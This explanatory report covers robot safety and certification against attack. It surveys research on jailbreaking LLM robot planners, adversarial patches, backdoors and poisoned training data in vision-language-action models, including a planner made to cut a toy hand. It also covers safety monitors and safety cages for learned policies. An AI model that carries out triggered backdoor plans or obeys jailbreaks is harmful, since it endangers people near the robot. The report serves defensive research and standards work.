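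The researchers also interrupted communication in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to rule out a fall in as many as one stop in five.

Certification needs far better evidence than that. In a Siemens reference system for ordinary machines, two monitored switches cut the power, and the whole emergency stop fails dangerously about once in 15,500 years. The humanoid uses a radio message and its balancing software instead of those switches. The software has no established failure rate and runs on a computer with no safety rating. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim a Performance Level for the complete system.

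Stopping a walking robot too abruptly can make it fall, so a faster stop is not always safer. A robot with one foot in the air usually has to finish its step before it can stop. Designers therefore have to plan for a stop at the worst moment in the walking cycle.

### What an adversary could do with a stop

Ding and colleagues considered accidents, but their findings also apply to attacks. An attacker who can only trigger a robot arm's emergency stop can usually do no more than interrupt production. The same access to a humanoid could be enough to injure someone.

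In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens simulated emergency stops by a G1 as it picked up an object, carried it and put it down. When they tested stops from 12,564 moments sampled at regular intervals, 28.7% ended in a collision or a fall.

Most of these were collisions, typically because the robot's upper body hit something as it moved to its resting posture. The stopping software did not account for the robot's surroundings, so a design that did should perform much better. The figure shows that engineers cannot assume that stopping a humanoid is harmless, but it does not estimate injuries, because the simulation counted every collision, whether or not it would have hurt a person.

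Some walking robots already let strangers trigger an emergency stop. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes three flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot Ghost Robotics makes for armed forces and security teams. One let anybody on the robot's Wi-Fi steer it or trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Another let an attacker shut out the real operator. As of early December, INCIBE's advisory listed no fix. A four-legged robot is probably less likely to topple than a humanoid, and the account does not describe what the Vision 60 does when its emergency stop is triggered.

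A legged robot is harder to stop safely when an intruder controls its computer. If a hijacked robot arm starts to swing, a worker can press the emergency stop, and on a design like ABB's the safety circuits cut the power regardless of the software. But a controlled stop on a G1 depends on software running on the robot, and Laflamme took over the computer that runs its movement. The worker may have to either rely on hijacked software or cut the power and let the robot fall. Cutting the power is clearly better if nobody is close to the robot, but that is hard to ensure when people and robots share a space.

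### Proposals for a safer stop

Sun and colleagues propose a neural network that continuously predicts whether the robot could stop safely from its current position. The robot stops early if the network predicts that a safe stop will soon be impossible. At a cautious setting, the network recognised 99.4% of unsafe moments in simulation but also raised a false alarm in 38% of safe ones. On data from a physical G1, it recognised 94.1% of unsafe moments.

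The researchers argued that recognising more than 99% of unsafe moments meets the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2. This is too optimistic. The figure comes from simulation, and in another simulated test the network's accuracy on unsafe moments fell from 88.8% to 74.7% when the floor had more grip than usual. But five months later, three of the same researchers, including Ding, wrote that such a monitor cannot support certification by itself.

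A study group of more than 60 members at the engineering association IEEE called for measurable definitions of stability, test methods, and standards for how a robot should behave when it falls (The Robot Report). In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, the group's leader, Prather, says its report is a roadmap for later standards.

Until such standards exist, Ding and colleagues recommend limiting the robot's walking speed and physically protecting people from a fall, which in practice means keeping them at a distance. In the longer term, they want to put a safety-rated computer on the robot to receive the stop command. This would also help against an intruder who takes over the robot's main computer, but only if the intruder cannot alter the safety-rated computer or the balancing software it relies on.

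## Experiments that mislead robots run by learned policies

The researchers who took over ABB, Universal Robots and Unitree machines had to get into a computer first. An adversary may not need to do this with robots run by learned policies, which are neural networks. Without tampering with the controller, the adversary can change what the robot sees, reads or hears, or the data it learned from.

### From an image to a movement

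Most of the research concerns vision-language-action models. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the three components of these models: a vision encoder that turns a camera image into numbers, a large language model that combines those numbers with the instruction, and a third component that translates the result into movement.

Suppose a worker tells an arm to put a blue cup on a plate. The encoder divides the camera image into small squares and converts each one into a list of numbers. The language model uses these lists and the instruction to predict the next movement, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Seven numbers describe the movement: three for how far the gripper shifts, three for how it turns, and one for whether it opens or closes. OpenVLA, one of the first open-source models of this kind, picks each number from 256 possible values. If the gripper could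 shift by at most 5 cm in either direction, those values would be about 0.4 mm apart. The arm moves, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats.

Engineers train the model on recorded demonstrations rather than programming it to recognise objects such as cups. It learns which movements tend to follow which images and words, but it also picks up unintended associations. Researchers can exploit these by calculating a printed pattern, known as an adversarial patch, that pushes the predicted movement away from the correct one.

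Poisoned training data create a different problem, called a backdoor. The adversary adds examples that teach the model to behave as the adversary chooses when it encounters a particular object, word or starting position (the trigger). Without the trigger, the robot seems to work normally.

Some models also follow written words in their surroundings. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used misleading signs to redirect software for drones and self-driving cars, as well as a real robotic vehicle. They did not test a robot arm. A stranger could presumably mislead a robot that converts speech to text by speaking to it.

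### Talking robots into harmful acts

In early experiments in 2024, several groups, including Robey and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, "jailbroke" robots that used a language model to plan their tasks. They worded requests so that the model ignored its safety rules. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) mentions a planner that could be led to put a mobile phone in a kettle.

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) note that such attacks aim to get past a model's filters and often have little to do with the robot's job. The adversary also has to be the one giving the orders. In later experiments, researchers misled robots whose operators had asked for something harmless.

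### ANNIE and the definition of harm

Many studies count any failed task as a successful attack, even if the arm only drops a sponge. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, object to this and base their definition of harm on ISO/TS 15066. They distinguish three levels:

- In a critical violation, the arm comes too close to a person while holding a dangerous tool.
- In a dangerous violation, the arm or its load moves too fast near a person, or the gripper lets go too early.
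- In a risky violation, the arm hits an object it should not touch.

The researchers defined these levels themselves. ISO/TS 15066 does not rank hazards this way, and its contact limits protect people and do not cover damage to furniture. But the definition at least distinguishes dangerous behavior from poor performance.

Huang and colleagues built nine simulated scenes, three for each level, in which a Franka arm handled objects such as knives, cups and forks. They attacked two fairly small policies, Baku and ACT, by slightly altering the camera images. For each scene, they trained another neural network to choose the direction in which to push the arm. The table shows averages over the three scenes at each level, with 20 test runs per scene.

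| Level | Violations with Baku | Violations with ACT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 83% | 60% | 72% |
| Dangerous | 60% | 43% | 52% |
| Risky | 53% | 47% | 50% |

The averages in the paper's introduction, 52% for critical and 67% for dangerous violations, do not match its detailed results. Rates for individual scenes ranged from 10% to 100%. In one comparison, pushing the arm in random directions caused a violation in 10% of runs, compared with 50% for the full attack. The success rate fell to 10% when the researchers had to calculate the attack on a substitute for ACT.

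This attack requires something like a break-in, because the attacker has to alter the images inside the camera, in the robot's memory or on their way to a server. Huang and colleagues consider this realistic because many robots send their images to the cloud, often over public Wi-Fi. Encrypting and authenticating the connection would stop attackers from altering images in transit, but would not protect against a tampered camera.

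They also used a physical UR3, a small Universal Robots arm, which had learned to cut an apple. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm turned its knife towards a person nearby and approached them. The researchers had applied the attack to recorded sequences and then replayed the resulting movements. The trials therefore show that a real arm will carry out such movements, but they are weaker evidence that a live attack would work, because the camera images would change as the arm moved.

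Existing safety functions could have prevented some of this harm. A speed limit outside the policy's control would have slowed an arm that moved too fast, but it would not have kept the gripper closed around a hot cup. Speed and separation monitoring should have stopped the arm with the knife before it reached the person. Power and force limiting would have reacted only once the blade touched skin.

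### Printed patterns in the camera's view

An attacker can mislead a robot with a printed pattern, without access to the robot's images. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the adversary sees only the beginning of a task and then places one fixed pattern in the robot's view. On a physical arm made by ROKAE, the pattern reduced task success from 72% to 12% in one test and from 58% to 8% in another, with 50 trials each. Simple image filters did little to counter the attack.

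The adversary still needs information from inside the model to calculate the pattern. However, many companies adapt publicly available models, and Wang, Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* that a pattern calculated on the public version may also work on a company's private one. They optimised seven kinds of pattern on one group of simulated tasks. Each pattern cut OpenVLA's success rate to 10% or less in all four groups of tasks they tested.

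Any unfamiliar picture can make a robot fail, so a fair test of an attack needs a harmless picture for comparison. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) included one. The tested policy failed 23.5% of the time with nothing added and 39.5% with the harmless picture. The attack succeeded 86.0% of the time with simulated patterns and 79.3% with physical ones. The presence of a picture may therefore account for about 16 percentage points of the failures, but the design of the pattern accounts for much more.

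In a demonstration from the same study, a Franka arm was putting a slice of bread in a basket. When the researchers held the printed pattern in view, the arm moved to a position they had chosen and stayed there until they took the pattern away. It then resumed its task, but moved to the chosen position again when they brought the pattern back.

Most failed tasks injure nobody. But in the bread demonstration the adversary chose the movement, so limits on where the arm may go matter. A virtual wall enforced by the safety controller would still work, because it depends on joint positions rather than camera images.

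### Poisoned training data

Li and colleagues compared several attacks on three models in simulation, then tried three of the attacks on a physical Franka arm. In one, they poisoned 4% of the training data so that the arm would carry out a different task, such as putting a piece of fried chicken on a plate, when a blue cube was in view and the instruction contained a particular phrase.

According to the paper, the attacks worked less well on the real arm than in simulation, but its figures for π0-fast, the model that ran the arm, show this for only one of the three attacks. The table compares π0-fast's average over four groups of simulated tasks with its results in 200 trials on the real arm.

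| Attack on π0-fast | Success in simulation | Success on the Franka arm |
|---|---|---|
| Printed pattern that disrupts the task | 25% | 42.5% |
| Backdoor that opens the gripper | 94% | 20% |
| Backdoor that starts a chosen task | 48% | 50% |

The 42.5% figure may overstate the pattern's effect because it includes every failed task, whatever the cause. Li and colleagues give no failure rate for the unpoisoned arm without the pattern. The arm with the task-changing backdoor failed in 40% of runs without a trigger, and if the unpoisoned arm was about as unreliable, the pattern had little effect. The 50% figure for the attacker's chosen task is hard to attribute to ordinary errors, because an arm is unlikely to complete that task by accident.

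The effect of printed patterns also varied greatly between models, so an attack rate measured on one model is a poor guide to another. The same type of pattern disrupted every simulated task with OpenVLA, but only 55% with SpatialVLA. Backdoors were more consistent. When the trigger included a word, the backdoor that opened the gripper worked on average in at least 92% of simulated runs with each model.

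*State Backdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the arm's position at the start of the task rather than by a strange object or word. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across five models and five real-world tasks, without affecting normal work. Searching the camera image for suspicious patterns would not reveal this trigger.

Integrators will struggle to find backdoors because they usually receive a model someone else has trained. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *TrustVLA* that end users cannot audit the pipelines that supply these models. Testing the finished application can reveal a backdoor only if a test happens to include the trigger.

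A force limit would have softened collisions in these experiments, such as when Li and colleagues' arm crashed into a rubbish bin. But no ordinary limit on speed, force or space prevents an arm from opening its gripper at the wrong moment. Releasing a piece of chicken this way did no harm, but releasing a heavy casting above someone's foot could injure them.

### The robot that cut a model hand

The best-known of these experiments comes from Binghamton University in New York State. Al Nahian and colleagues attacked a language model that writes a plan as a list of steps for other software to carry out, not a vision-language-action model. Their paper was accepted for IROS 2026, a large robotics conference.

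Al Nahian and colleagues hid a backdoor in the small add-on that a robot's owner trains to adapt a language model to a particular job. The model stays unchanged on a server. Their adversary can poison the training data or interfere with the training, and can later insert a trigger word into an instruction, but does not need access to the robot's hardware or the server.

The experiment covered seven language models, with two trigger words each. The attack scored between 97.3% and 100%, but the measure gives partial credit. The harmful plan had three steps (find a knife, pick it up, cut the hand), and a plan with only two of them counted as two-thirds of a success. The attack was very effective even at 97.3%, though up to 8% of the plans could then have lacked the last step.

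Without a trigger word, at least 99.4% of the plans had no harmful steps. Al Nahian and colleagues also had five of the models plan six household tasks in a simulator. On average, each model did slightly better with the backdoor than without it, so a buyer who tested only normal instructions would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

The physical demonstration used a UR5e arm on a wheeled base, with a toy knife and a toy hand on the table. The instruction was to serve an apple, with a trigger word added. The robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and cut the toy hand. The paper does not report how many physical attempts were made, so the demonstration shows that an arm can carry out such a plan, but not how reliably.

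The success rates refer to plans written by language models, and the only physical robot was one arm on wheels. Press coverage made the result sound broader. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reported a near-100% success rate "across various robot models" and warned about humanoids.

The UR5e has built-in speed and force limits, but the paper does not discuss them. Cutting an apple and cutting a hand can require similar speed and force, so limits that allow one would probably allow the other. A separate sensor that stops the arm when a hand comes near could have prevented the injury, but it would also have made it difficult for the robot to hand anyone the apple.

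### Hazards that force limits cannot detect

ISO/TS 15066 allows a robot to press on a clamped hand with a force of 140 newtons. Over a flat surface of 10 cm², that force produces a pressure of 0.14 newtons per square millimetre. If the edge of a blade touches only 1 mm² of skin, the same force produces a thousand times the pressure.

An integrator who knew about the knife would find that contact with it exceeds the specification's pressure limit, but integrators check the tools and workpieces they expect. A conventionally programmed robot picks up the same part every time, whereas a robot with a learned policy may pick up anything within reach. Its safety controller can measure how hard the arm is pushing without having any information about what is in the gripper.

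An unexpected tool also weakens speed and separation monitoring, though less severely. If the arm picks up a knife with a 20 cm blade, it reaches 20 cm farther than the integrator assumed when calculating the separation distance, so the margin shrinks by the same amount.

A robot can cause harm without hitting anyone. Altaweel and colleagues assembled a set of harmful household plans that include fires, electrical hazards and contaminated drinks. A robot could carry out most of them slowly and gently, without exceeding any force or speed limit. In their demonstration, a UR5e threw away a container of medicine.

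ISO 12100 recommends removing the hazard first, so an integrator can start by keeping knives, hot liquids and chemicals out of the arm's reach. This is practical for a robot that packs boxes, but not for one that cooks. Huang and colleagues argue for strict separation between people and hazardous tools, which would prevent robots from doing many of the proposed household tasks while anyone is nearby.

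All of this assumes that the safety functions are independent of the policy. If the system that detects people uses a neural network and the same camera as the policy, one printed pattern could conceivably mislead both. A laser scanner connected to a separate safety controller does not have this weakness. None of these studies seems to report how an arm's own safety functions responded during an attack, so the case for relying on those functions is based only on how they work.

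### Defences and their cost

Several groups have tried to make the policies harder to mislead. Wang, Xu and Li's software uses sensors in the robot's joints to calculate where the arm should appear in the camera image, then compares this with where the model seems to locate it. A large difference suggests an attack, and the software hides the suspicious part of the image from the model.

*RECLAIM* (2026) describes software that alters the image before the policy uses it, guided by the policy's attention and responses. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) trains the policy on attacked examples so that it can recover when the pattern has gone but the arm is already in the wrong place.

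| Defence | Where tested | Task success under attack, undefended | Task success under attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing image and joint sensors (Wang, Xu and Li) | Physical WidowX arm, 20 runs | 25% | 80% |
| Altering the image (*RECLAIM*) | Runs against one type of pattern | 0% | 53% |
| Recovery training (*Beyond Patch Removal*) | Simulation, 26 runs | 8% | 49% |

Without an attack, the WidowX arm succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, so the first defence restored most of its performance. The defence also held up against patterns that Wang, Xu and Li designed to evade it, because those patterns did less damage. But it relies on an accurately calibrated camera and joint readings that have not been tampered with, and its makers designed it for printed patterns, not poisoned training data.

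In *Beyond Patch Removal*, the policy issues movements in short batches, and recovery depends on how soon the defence steps in. Success is 49% if the defence steps in after one batch and 22% if it steps in after five. The training slightly reduced success in normal work, from 93.3% to 90.0%, a difference of about one of the 30 runs.

Defences against backdoors have done worse. Li and colleagues tried adding a protective sentence to every instruction, which reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to zero but also stopped the robot from doing any normal work. Adding noise to the images had no effect. Using a language model to look for suspicious instructions reduced the success rate only to 55%.

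Altaweel and colleagues propose having a second language model judge whether a robot's written plan is safe. They compared judging the whole plan with checking each step while keeping track of the surroundings. With Grok-3-mini as the judge, the whole-plan method caught 95.5% of harmful plans, and 93% of its alarms were correct. Checking each step caught slightly fewer, and only 69% of the alarms were correct, because the judge mistook harmless actions, such as walking towards a bin, for threats. Step-by-step checking helped some weaker judges, which had missed up to half of the harmful plans.

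These judges were small or older models, and current ones may well do better. The approach is promising because a language model can detect dangers that force limits cannot, such as detergent being put in a coffee machine. However, it needs a written plan and a trustworthy description of the surroundings, and a vision-language-action model may produce movements without a readable plan.

Most of these defences also aim to keep the robot working. In the WidowX test, the defended arm still failed in 4 of 20 attacked runs, and the success rate does not show whether any of those failures would have been dangerous. For an arm beside a person, it may be better for the alarm to trigger a protective stop than to let the policy continue with part of the image hidden. Each false alarm would then interrupt work, and a factory can measure how often this happens before deciding whether to accept it.

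## Proposals for certifying robots against attack

An alarm that detects a misleading image protects people only if something the attacker does not control then stops the arm. One proposal for stricter certification is based on this requirement. Others concern how engineers argue that a robot is safe, who tests it, and what happens to its certificate after an update.

### A safety controller that the policy cannot rewrite

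The most direct proposal is to put the safety functions in a small, separate controller that neither the network nor the learned policy can reprogram. The main computer could command any movement, but the small controller would stop the arm if the movement exceeded a limit.

The idea of separate safety monitors is older than networked cobots. Gleirscher and colleagues cite a 1986 thesis by R. H. Jones that described such monitors for emergency stops and for limits on speed and force. The Siemens researchers who tested a humanoid's stop want something similar for walking robots. The most detailed guidance on learned components is in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

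Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, summarise its three designs. In the first, a monitor watches the learned component while the robot runs and switches to a simpler, conventional controller when it detects danger, which might move the arm to a known position or cut the power. In the second, the learned component keeps controlling the robot, but a supervisor (a "safety cage") keeps its commands within safe limits. In the third, several learned models vote on what to do. Voting is the weakest of these designs against an adversary, because an image that causes errors in one model often causes errors in others.

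The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller early enough for it to succeed. An arm that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly to a stop in another 0.4 seconds travels 0.3 m, so the monitor must switch at least that far before a virtual wall. At 2 m/s with the same brakes, the distance is 1 m. Engineers can calculate such boundaries for more complicated movements, but the boundaries are usually conservative, so the arm stops sooner than necessary.

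Certification is easier because an assessor can concentrate on the monitor, the fallback controller and the brakes, which are simple enough to check thoroughly. Testing alone could not show that a learned policy is as reliable as a safety function. To be 95% confident that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, the limit for PL d, engineers would need about three million hours of operation without one, which would take a single robot 342 years. Such statistics also assume, as TR 5469 notes, that the test data resemble what the robot encounters at work, and an adversary who holds up a printed pattern makes that assumption false.

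The proposal has some practical difficulties. Somebody must be able to change the limits when the task changes, so the controller cannot be completely locked. Requiring a physical key at the robot would keep out an intruder on the network, but it would also prevent an integrator from adjusting the limits remotely. If the limits are very tight, the learned policy does little more than follow them, and there is no point in having one.

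A controller protects people only from dangers it can measure, and it may not detect that the arm has picked up a knife. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that interrupting an action can also create a risk. For example, an arm that stops while lowering a heavy part leaves it hanging above the bench. Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers in advance approve a safe way to interrupt each action, then test it by randomly withdrawing the robot's permission to act.

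### What a learned component may do

TR 5469 classifies learned components by their role in the safety system. The robot examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the document.

| Usage level | Role of the learned component | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in the safety system | A neural network recognises people and slows the arm |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but makes no decisions | A neural network looks for signs of a failing sensor |
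| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A language model drafts code or tests for the safety controller |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A policy often drives the arm up to its speed limit |
| D | Is separated so well that it cannot affect the safety function | A policy runs on a computer that cannot interfere with the safety controller |

A second scale describes how well engineers can check the component. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. Deep neural networks usually belong to Class II or III. A Class III component is acceptable only at Level D, which is also the only level where a component may keep learning while it works.

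Integrators therefore have a strong incentive to claim Level D for a learned policy. But the document's example of Level C is a component that changes how often the safety system has to act, and a policy that moves an arm near people could easily do that. A Level D claim also depends on keeping the policy separate from the safety functions, and an adversary who takes over the main computer may be able to defeat that separation.

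The document discusses misleading images and poisoned training data at length, and reports that researchers have defeated several known defences, but it explicitly leaves out how to control malicious action arising from a cyber threat. It also accepts that protection against misleading inputs may be unnecessary if the only possible victims are the possible attackers. This exception would rarely apply in a factory, where a resentful employee could hurt a colleague.

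TR 5469 contains no requirements. ISO and the IEC are developing it into a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. DIN, the German standards body, lists Part 1 as requirements (in *Artificial intelligence*) and Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will contain examples. According to the original proposal, published by BSI, AI was hard for industries to use because existing functional safety standards did not fully cover it. BSI says the new series will include "general considerations" on how security threats can affect safety, which sounds far less demanding than a required level of protection.

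None of the three parts seems to have been published yet. The comment period for a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*), and ELISA's workshop slides from June 2026, *AI-based Tooling*, still list the project as a draft. In an announcement for a talk, exida, a functional safety company, says the work is taking longer than expected and asks whether the proposed methods are adequate or crucial ones are missing. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a paper critical of TR 5469's treatment of system architecture, calls it an open question how to verify learned components in safety-critical uses.

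The committee has good reasons to continue anyway. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025) that an engineer who uses AI in a safety function today would have to explain after an accident why they took the risk. Some day, an engineer might instead have to explain not using AI that could have prevented the accident.

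### One argument for safety and security

Gleirscher and colleagues examined how safety and security engineers could work together on cobots, a practice they call co-assurance. In one approach, a single team analyses both safety and security. In another, developed by Johnson and Kelly, the two groups work separately but must exchange information and settle conflicts at set points. The second is more realistic for most companies, since few engineers are expert in both fields.

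The result would be a structured argument supported by evidence. For example, the claim that an arm will not hit a worker's chest faster than 0.54 m/s depends on at least three others: the safety function works reliably, 0.54 m/s is the correct limit, and nobody can change the limit without permission. Safety engineers would normally provide evidence for the first two and security engineers for the third. If a researcher later finds a way to change the limit without permission, everyone can see that the safety claim no longer holds.

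Safety engineers already have methods they can extend to attacks. In a hazard and operability study, they ask what would happen if each function did too much, did too little or acted too late. When they consider why an arm might move too fast, they could list an intruder alongside a sensor fault and a typing error. System-Theoretic Process Analysis treats the robot as a controlled process and can find dangers that arise when every part works as specified, so it is well suited to analyzing attacks that alter safety limits.

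Safety and security measures can also conflict. Gleirscher and colleagues give the example of an access rule that denies someone the data they need to keep a robot safe. Detailed logs help investigators after an attack, but writing them could slow a critical function or even make it freeze. The response to an intrusion may do more harm than the intrusion. Shutting down a compromised computer is a normal security measure, but it would be dangerous if that computer were keeping a humanoid robot upright. If safety and security engineers meet only after finishing their designs, they will discover such conflicts late.

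The quality of a joint argument depends on the people who write it, and a design change can immediately make it out of date. Safety and security engineers have to meet more than once, because the way a measure is implemented can undermine safety or security even if the plan was sound. They also need evidence from suppliers, who may provide a security fix only as a finished program that nobody else can inspect. The 2020 work illustrates safety better than security. Its example, a spot-welding cell, has a table of hazards and protective measures but no corresponding table of attacks.

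### Matching security levels to performance levels

Another idea is to set a minimum security level for each safety function according to its PL or SIL. For example, a function that needs PL d might also have to meet Security Level 2 or 3 of IEC 62443, so more important functions would have stronger protection against attackers. ISO 10218:2025 contains no such rule.

The idea is appealing because it uses scales that engineers already know, but a PL is a poor guide to how much security a function needs, because it depends partly on how often people are in danger and whether they could escape. A function can be rated PL c because it prevents a slight injury to someone who is often present and can hardly escape, or because it prevents a permanent or fatal injury to someone who is rarely present and can usually escape. An attacker can wait until somebody is there and make the arm move too fast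 to avoid, so the function that prevents the more serious injury needs much better protection.

Most industrial arms also need PL d for their safety functions, so a rule matching security levels to performance levels would give nearly all of them the same security level. A committee could get the same result more simply by setting one minimum level for anything that can change a safety parameter. If it wanted to distinguish between robots, it could base each robot's level on the worst injury the arm could cause at full speed, without lowering the level because people are rarely exposed or might escape. This would also cover light Class I arms that are kept slow only by a software setting.

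Another difficulty is that the two scales measure different things. Engineers can add the failure rates of a sensor, a controller and a brake to get the rate for the whole safety function, but security levels don't add up this way because an attacker needs only one weak part.

### Attack testing before approval

A manufacturer's own threat assessment can miss threats even when it is honest. This proposal would make penetration testing by an outside laboratory a condition of approval. In such a test, which is normal in computer security, specialists try to break into a product with its owner's permission. Gleirscher and colleagues called for more rigorous testing of cobots. The EU considered a similar requirement for robot controllers but dropped it from the final Cyber Resilience Act.

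The most useful test might give testers full control of the main computer and have them try to raise a speed limit, move a virtual wall or prevent an emergency stop, with nobody within the arm's reach. This would test claims like Universal Robots' that the safety functions are independent, and the result would not depend on how well a particular factory protects its network.

A successful break-in would prove that the robot is vulnerable. If a laboratory fails to break in during ten days, however, a more skilled team might still succeed, and so might the same team a year later with better tools. The test result cannot be converted into a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

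Tests are even weaker against poisoned training data. TR 5469 warns that an attacker can design the poisoned data so that the network passes normal tests. It suggests removing parts of the network that ordinary inputs rarely activate, and briefly retraining the network on data from a protected source. These measures may reduce the danger, but they also change the policy, which then needs to be tested again.

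Outside testing takes time and money, and laboratories would have to find enough people who understand both robots and attacks. AI may reduce the cost, since models can already break into simulated company networks cheaply, but human testers would still have to check that a physical arm stopped.

### Certificates that follow updates and retraining

An assessor examines one version of a robot's software, but later updates replace that version. A fix for a security flaw in the safety controller might also change how quickly the arm stops, so somebody should validate the robot again. Waiting for that validation leaves the flaw open, and publishing the fix may help attackers find it. Installing the fix before validation closes the flaw sooner but leaves people working beside an arm that nobody has fully checked.

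Factories seldom handle security flaws well. Zhu and colleagues write that industrial robots don't commonly receive regular updates because owners want them to run without interruption. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, engineers rarely consider how security patches affect safety. Many manufacturers also lack the skills to judge quickly whether a new flaw is dangerous, and sometimes have to decide what to do before a fix exists.

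Gleirscher and colleagues want assurance to continue throughout a robot's life, with more of the analysis automated. This would require the manufacturer to decide before the first sale which tests each kind of change needs. A fix to the display software might need only a quick check if the safety controller is truly separate. A change to the safety controller would require new stopping tests and perhaps new force measurements, which can take hours. Until the tests are finished, the factory could switch off the affected network service, slow the arm down or keep people away from it.

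Retraining a policy is more difficult because engineers cannot easily isolate what has changed. TR 5469 explains that adding training data to reduce one risk can affect how the network handles others, so testing only the corrected behaviour is not enough. To be 95% confident that a retrained policy mishandles fewer than one part in 1,000, a factory needs about 3,000 attempts without an error. At 30 seconds per part, that takes 25 hours, which is practical four times a year but not every night.

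A system that approves updates automatically would also be an attractive target, since anyone who controlled it could get a harmful version certified.

### Objections to stricter certification

Manufacturers can reasonably object that nobody knows how likely an attack is. Without an agreed estimate, a regulator cannot calculate how many injuries a rule would prevent or compare the rule with spending on better guards. This is a good argument against a calculated security rating, but a much weaker one against requiring a login or a separate safety controller. Safety standards already deal with programming mistakes without relying on a failure rate, by requiring careful development.

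The cost to small integrators is a more serious problem. A manufacturer that spends €1 million on security for one design and sells 10,000 arms adds only €100 to the cost of each. A workshop that had to commission an attack test for its only cobot would bear the whole cost itself. Most of the testing should therefore take place at the manufacturer, and the workshop should check its own network, tools and layout.

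For many companies, isolation will be cheaper than any of these proposals. Gleirscher and colleagues report that companies already resort to barriers, or to having people and robots work at different times, because they find the guidance on collaborative robots inadequate. As ABB argued in 2017, a fence with a reliable interlock protects workers no matter how an attacker got in. It is probably the best solution for tasks that do not require people and robots to share a space. Isolating only the network is less reliable, and it rules out remote updates.

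No injuries from attacks have been confirmed, whereas accidents with robots have killed dozens of workers. A factory that can afford only one improvement will therefore probably prevent more harm by fixing a known accident hazard. This is a reason to begin with measures that help with both accidents and attacks. A separate controller protects people from software faults as well as intruders, and a protected log can help explain any accident and make the incident record more informative. In 2020, Gleirscher and colleagues knew of no research on how to investigate a cobot after an attack or accident.

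### An assembly arm under the current rules

Suppose a factory in the European Union buys an arm in February 2027 to fit electrical connectors into plastic housings beside a worker. A learned policy on the main computer moves the arm, and conventional electronics limit its speed, force and working space. The supplier retrains the policy every three months and sends it over the internet. An integrator takes the arm through these steps:

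| Step | Main documents | Assessor | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | ISO 10218-1:2025 and ISO 13849-1 | Manufacturer | No minimum security level or compulsory attack test |
| Learned policy | ISO/TR 22100-5 and TR 5469, as guidance | Integrator, if anyone | No required test for misleading images or poisoned data |
| Finished application | ISO 10218-2:2025 | Integrator | The threat assessment may rely on a network that later changes |
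| Legal approval | Machinery Regulation | Integrator | No outside body checks the resistance to attack |
| Updates | Machinery Regulation and the handbook | Supplier and user | A new policy rarely requires a new assessment |

ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021) helps designers consider machine learning in a risk assessment, but only for machines meant to act within specific limits. It does not cover learned safety systems. This arm's policy performs no safety function, so the integrator does not need a notified body. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to supply updates does not apply, because the factory bought the arm before December 2027.

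In the United States, the integrator would use R15.06-2025 instead. New Equipment Digest's *New ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 U.S. Standard Updates Safety Rules for Industrial Robots* reports plans for a third part on using robot cells safely, which might help the factory after the integrator leaves. The Association for Manufacturing Technology's *Functional Safety of Artificial Intelligence for Machinery Applications* (2020) provides American guidance on AI in safety functions, but it would apply to this arm only if the policy performed a safety function.

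Every company involved could follow these rules honestly and still not know what would happen if an intruder took over the main computer. If the safety electronics accept new limits from that computer, the intruder could double the permitted speed; otherwise, the original limit still protects the worker. The documents do not require an outside laboratory to check whether the electronics accept new limits.

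### The same arm under the proposals

With all five proposals in force, the documents and assessors would change as follows:

| Step | Main documents | Assessor | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | ISO 10218-1 with a minimum security level for changing safety parameters | Manufacturer and an independent laboratory | Flaws that the laboratory misses |
| Learned policy | TS 22440, once published | Integrator, using the supplier's test results | Poisoned data that the tests do not reveal |
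| Finished application | ISO 10218-2 with a joint safety and security argument | Integrator and an outside reviewer | Mistakes in the argument or in suppliers' evidence |
| Legal approval | Machinery Regulation, amended to require outside assessment | Notified body | Cost and limited capacity |
| Updates | The manufacturer's list of tests for each kind of change | Supplier, or the laboratory for changes to the safety controller | Delay when the safety controller itself has a flaw |

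Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the arm's remote update service. The factory can install the fix the same day without repeating the force measurements, because the laboratory has already tried and failed to change the safety limits from the main computer. An intruder who got in before the fix could have stopped production or made the arm move badly, but would have needed a flaw the laboratory had missed, or someone to turn the key beside the arm, to raise the speed limit.

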